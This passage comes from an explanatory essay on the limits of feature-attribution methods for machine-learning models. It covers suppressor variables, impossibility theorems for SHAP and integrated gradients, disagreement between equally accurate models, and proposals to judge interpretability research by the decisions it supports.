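where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the random error has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on who has diabetes. But a model that knows what a patient ate should interpret the glucose reading accordingly. After a small breakfast (carbohydrate = 25), a reading of 130 is 35 above the level expected without diabetes, and the probability of diabetes is about 99%. After a large one (carbohydrate = 100), the same reading is only 5 above the expected level, and the probability is below 0.1%.

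The Shapley values therefore link larger breakfasts to a lower predicted risk, as if carbohydrates protected people from diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose, so among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate larger breakfasts are less likely to have diabetes. The apparent effect of age in the kidney disease simulation had the wrong sign for the same reason.

### What follows for discovery and intervention

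Haufe and colleagues conclude that an attribution cannot show a scientist that a feature is related to the outcome, let alone that it causes it. Nor can an attribution reliably guide intervention. Shielding both electrodes from electrical noise would not prevent a seizure. It would not change the model's output either, because removing the noise from both readings leaves the difference between them the same. The output changes only if somebody edits one of the readings in the software. For example, replacing the reference reading of 3 with 0 raises the output from 1 to 4.

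The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be using it to predict performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from some other feature. An auditor can't tell which from the attribution alone.

A readable model has the same problem, which limits what Rudin's advice to avoid black boxes can achieve. The seizure detector is already a formula with two weights, and Haufe and colleagues point out that the best linear model in their examples is unique and gives weight to the suppressor. The usual tests of faithfulness would not detect the problem either. A common test is to delete a highlighted feature and see whether the predictions get worse. Deleting the reference reading makes them much worse, so the explanation passes.

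That result is also the obvious reply to Haufe and colleagues. With the same normally distributed noise, a detector using only the main electrode would be right only about 63% of the time, while one using both electrodes is always right. An engineer who removed the reference electrode because it was unrelated to seizures would ruin the detector. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that suppressors depend on the outcome once the other features are known, which is why models use them.

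The reply justifies the attribution, because the reference electrode does matter for prediction, but it does not help a scientist who takes "important" to mean "involved in seizures". Haufe and colleagues want a method to give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature by itself is associated with the outcome. They consider this a minimum requirement for discovery, intervention and checking models, but it seems too strict for discovery. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin tosses, each +1 or −1, and the outcome is their product. Neither toss by itself is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it. A method that gave both tosses a score of zero would miss the kind of joint effect that scientists use complex models to find. Martin and Haufe recognise this difficulty and conclude that looking at features one at a time is not enough.

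Some newer methods try to remove suppressors without this loss. One approach scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the seizure example, the covariance is 1 for the main electrode and 0 for the reference electrode, as a neurologist would want. Gjølbye and colleagues calculate the covariance separately in the neighbourhood of each case, to handle curved and joint effects as well. Their method produced fewer false positives than other methods on artificial images where they knew the right answer. Martin and Haufe instead calculate what would happen if somebody set the other features to their values, which cuts those features off from their usual causes. Their method then gives breakfast no credit for predicting diabetes. But it needs a causal diagram and assumes no hidden confounders, so the user must already know a good deal about how the data arose.

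Nobody knows how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI* says the extent is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### What accuracy and faithfulness leave unchecked

The seizure detector is perfectly accurate, but it subtracts noise from the signal, whereas noise adds to the signal in the brain recording. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this gap between a model and the world is general. A test of accuracy compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and a test of faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism that produced the outcomes. Oh and Jin conclude that even perfect accuracy and faithfulness cannot show that an explanation describes that mechanism.

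They support this with three cases, the first of which ordinary testing can catch. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Heat maps highlighted some regions that had nothing to do with disease, including the markers that distinguish left from right. The maps were right about the networks, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance.

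Suppose that radiographers at every test hospital position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that detects the position would then make the same predictions as one that detects the disease, so accuracy scores could not distinguish them. An image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position could, but none would appear in the test data by chance. Someone would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions all patients the same way. Choosing a suitable alteration or ward requires knowledge of radiography that the model does not contain.

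Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a model that gives the correct output for every possible input and uses no irrelevant feature. Two such models can compute the same answers by different steps, and only one of them may match the real mechanism. Both are perfectly accurate, and both can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist with the matching model would believe something true about the mechanism, but only by luck, since a colleague with the other model would have equally good grounds for a false belief. Similarly, a good clock shows when the sun will be highest, but a complete description of its quartz crystal would not mention that the Earth turns.

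One response is to build causal knowledge into the model, so that it must follow the right steps. Oh and Jin accept that this can exclude some false explanations, including those based on the patient's position. But the researcher supplied that part of the structure, so finding it in the explanation is not a discovery. Prescribing the steps also doesn't determine how the model carries out each one.

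### Four philosophers on what a black box can teach

Oh and Jin's argument builds on a debate about whether a model can give knowledge when nobody understands how it works. Juan Durán argues that a reliable method justifies belief in its results even when its workings are hidden. Oh and Jin agree, but only about predictions. A doctor may reasonably believe a well-tested model's diagnosis, but the same test record does not justify a belief about how the disease develops.

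Emily Sullivan compares neural networks to idealised scientific models, which help people understand a subject even though they simplify or distort it. She argues that a network can suggest how something might work, provided that other evidence links what the network has learned to the real phenomenon. She has since argued that a model can be useful without resembling what it represents. Oh and Jin see this as support for their own view, because the link then has to come from outside the model.

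Will Fleisher treats the explanation itself as an idealisation. LIME's straight line is a simplified model of another model, and he argues that people can learn from it despite its inaccuracies, much as physics students learn from frictionless planes. He is responding to Rudin's objection that an explanation which departs from the black box must mislead. His argument supports using explanations to understand the model, but it doesn't establish whether the model resembles the world. Carlos Zednik sees explanations as tools for exploration, which fits Oh and Jin's view of what explanations can do.

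Oh and Jin therefore distinguish between claiming that the world works as an explanation suggests and claiming that it might. An accurate model and a faithful explanation cannot establish the stronger claim. The weaker claim can be worth investigating, but it also needs outside support, such as an existing theory or a possible experiment, because the explanation alone does not show which features belong to the phenomenon and which are quirks of the data. The knot theorists treated their attribution as a claim of the weaker kind, and so did the retinal researchers when they measured new photographs.

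Accuracy can be evidence about causes, though not conclusive evidence, if models that predict well in many different settings tend to use real causes more often than other models do. Researchers would have to learn whether models in their field have that tendency from cases where they already know the causes. Oh and Jin's conclusion therefore holds in a milder form. Accuracy and faithfulness may make a claim about causes more plausible, but how much depends on knowledge from elsewhere.

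### An impossibility theorem about the model itself

The objections so far concern what an attribution shows about the world, assuming that it describes the model. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024) that some attributions can be useless even for answering a simple question about the model, such as whether its output would rise or fall if a feature increased a little.

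Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline set of cases. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Marginal SHAP values have both properties, and so do integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the case. Plain gradients and LIME do not. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP values but did not prove one.

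There are also two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes some cases in which the feature's value lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain a model that behaves in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and follows straight lines of any slope outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but a class of only linear models does not.

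A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a model has one feature, the case to explain has the value 0, and the baseline cases are split evenly between 0 and 3. Near 0, model A rises and model B falls, but both output −4 at 3.

| | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 3 | Average over the baseline | Attribution at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| Model B | 0 | −1 | −4 | −2 | 2 |

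The attribution is 2 for both models, because it depends only on the output at 0 and the average over the baseline. It doesn't show that a small increase raises the output of A and lowers that of B. If both models instead reached +4 at 3, both attributions would be −2. There is only one feature here, and the problem comes from the model's behaviour far from the case, unlike in the formula 2a + 4ab, where it came from two features acting together.

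The general proof uses the same construction. Let g₀ and g₁ be any two ways in which the output could respond to feature j near the case, such as rising and falling. For either of them, call it g, build a model f that uses only feature j and matches g near the case. Completeness and linearity then fix the attribution as

φⱼ = g(xⱼ) − (average of f over the baseline).

Changing the slope of f outside the neighbourhood changes the average but not the behaviour near the case, so φⱼ can take any value. We can therefore choose slopes that make φⱼ 0 for both models. The other features' attributions are also 0, because neither model uses those features.

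Now suppose that a user has some rule for deciding from the attributions whether a model behaves like g₀ or g₁. The rule receives the same numbers for both models, so it must answer "g₁" with the same probability, c, for each. It is right about the g₁ model with probability c and about the g₀ model with probability 1 − c. These add up to 1, which is also what a coin toss achieves. The theorem states this as

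specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

where specificity is the rule's worst success rate over all models that behave like g₀, and sensitivity is its worst success rate over all models that behave like g₁.

So a positive attribution does not guarantee that raising a feature will raise the output, and a feature with zero attribution may still have an effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results because their Shapley values were near zero. That inference is invalid without further assumptions.

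### From the worst case to ordinary models

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a user's rule counts as failing if it fails for a single model, even if it would work for every model that anyone is likely to train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. They first calculate how often the sign of an attribution is wrong in a simple family of models, a·xⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the case to explain is x = 1. For example, if the model is x² − x and the baseline values average 0 and have an average square of 0.75, the attribution is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, although a small increase in x raises the output. Under their conditions on the baseline, the sign is wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models in the family.

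They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They checked whether the attributions showed which direction would raise the output and which features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did better than guessing on images.

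Wang, Ragodos and colleagues found that SHAP usually got the direction of a feature's effect right. This seems to conflict with these results because the two teams used the attributions differently. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to infer the direction from a single attribution, while Wang and colleagues looked at how the attribution changed as the feature changed. In the example above, the attribution at 0 is 2 for both models, but at 1 it would be 3 for model A and 1 for model B, so comparing the two attributions for a model reveals the direction. This works reliably when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, but it can fail when features act together, as it did for age in the heart disease model.

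The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is more direct. Anyone who wants to know how a model responds to a change can make the change and run the model. They prove that this works if the output cannot change faster than some known rate L. To find out whether the output ever moves by at least ε within a distance δ, the user runs the model at n random points in that range. The chance of detecting such a movement is

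1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

with no false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance. That is cheap compared with SHAP, which in their own experiments on tables averaged over 100 baseline cases and 500 combinations of features. The cost rises steeply when several features may change together. For ten features, the same guarantee takes about 20,000 runs.

Günther and colleagues similarly recommended that suppliers print the real change in the prediction beside a SHAP plot. Both remedies need access to the model, which someone refused a loan rarely has. They also show only how the model behaves. Running the seizure detector with a different reference reading would correctly show that the output changes, but the change would have nothing to do with seizures.

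### Equally accurate models with different explanations

An explanation describes one model, but a dataset often supports many models that predict equally well. If those models use different features, faithful explanations of them will differ, and a scientist who trained only one model would not know that the others had different explanations.

The disagreement can arise solely from the random numbers used in training. *Signal or noise?* compared accurate networks that read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The networks had the same data and task but started from different random seeds. Their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The correlation was only 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where one would expect few parts of the recording to matter.

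*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every pair of features in order. Suppose a lender's data include income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated, and one accurate model relies more on income while another relies more on the ratio. Any fixed order of the two features is unfaithful to one of the models, and an order that follows each model changes with retraining. The only other option is to declare a tie, which leaves the pair unordered.

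The size of the problem depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting tends to keep using whichever correlated feature it picked first. Caraker and colleagues calculate that, in an idealised version of the algorithm, the favoured feature receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of an equally useful one, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, that is about 2.8 times as much. The lasso keeps one feature and drops the other, so the ratio is infinite. In a random forest, which builds its trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

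A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68%. This matters in lending because American lenders must give refused applicants reasons. With the same data and type of model, whether a lender blames an applicant's income or their debts could depend on the random seed.

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP values, which they report reduces reversals to below 1%. Equally useful features then rank equally. This is more accurate than an arbitrary order, and it may also be informative, since a tie indicates that the data cannot separate the features. But the average does not describe any single model. A lender that uses one of the 25 to decide on loans still owes its applicants the reasons for that model's decisions.

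Disagreement between good models is therefore a reason not to read a ranking as a fact about the world. Agreement is harder to interpret, though it was a good sign in Wang and colleagues' simulations. At the factory in Lenzburg, a second model picked out the same two processes, which gave some reassurance.

But agreement can only rule out errors that the models don't share. Every accurate seizure detector has to subtract the reference reading, so the explanations of a thousand such detectors would all highlight a feature unrelated to seizures. Likewise, if models all rely on how radiographers position their patients, their explanations will agree, and averaging them will give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

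### Judging explanations by the decisions they support

Several of these researchers recommend starting from the question an explanation should answer. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their task exactly and then look for a method that solves it. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what information a doctor, developer or regulator needs, state formally what a correct answer would be, and test methods on artificial data where that answer is known. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to let users interpret the output, but developers can do this well only after deciding what users need the interpretation for.

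In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a more practical standard. They would judge research on explaining models by the decisions it makes possible outside the field, counting only those that people would not have taken otherwise. They rate work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well the researchers tested whether that action helps. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both.

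Orgad and colleagues add that an explanation method should be compared with ordinary alternatives as well as with other explanation methods. For explanations that people use in their work, Orgad and colleagues would measure whether the users perform better, whether they understand the explanation, and whether it stays the same under small changes such as a new random seed. They report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on this subject had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

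The Lenzburg study does well by this standard because an experiment tested the specific change its attributions suggested. The study of windscreen trim was just as precise, but it did not test its recommendations. Orgad and colleagues cite the AlphaZero study as an example that scores high on both counts, which seems generous for a study of four players with no control group.

One objection, which Orgad and colleagues attribute to the computer scientist David Bau, is that nobody can tell in advance which basic research will be useful. They accept this and say exploratory work should continue. They want researchers to track whether it eventually leads to anything, but don't demand immediate results.

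The standard also doesn't address whether an explanation is true. Testing a decision avoids most of the problems in this section because it measures the outcome directly, regardless of why the model highlighted a feature. But a decision can succeed even when the explanation behind it was wrong, so one success is weak evidence for the explanation. Some people also need the explanation itself to be right. Evidence that a lender's explanations lead to good decisions on average would not help an applicant who wants to contest a refusal.
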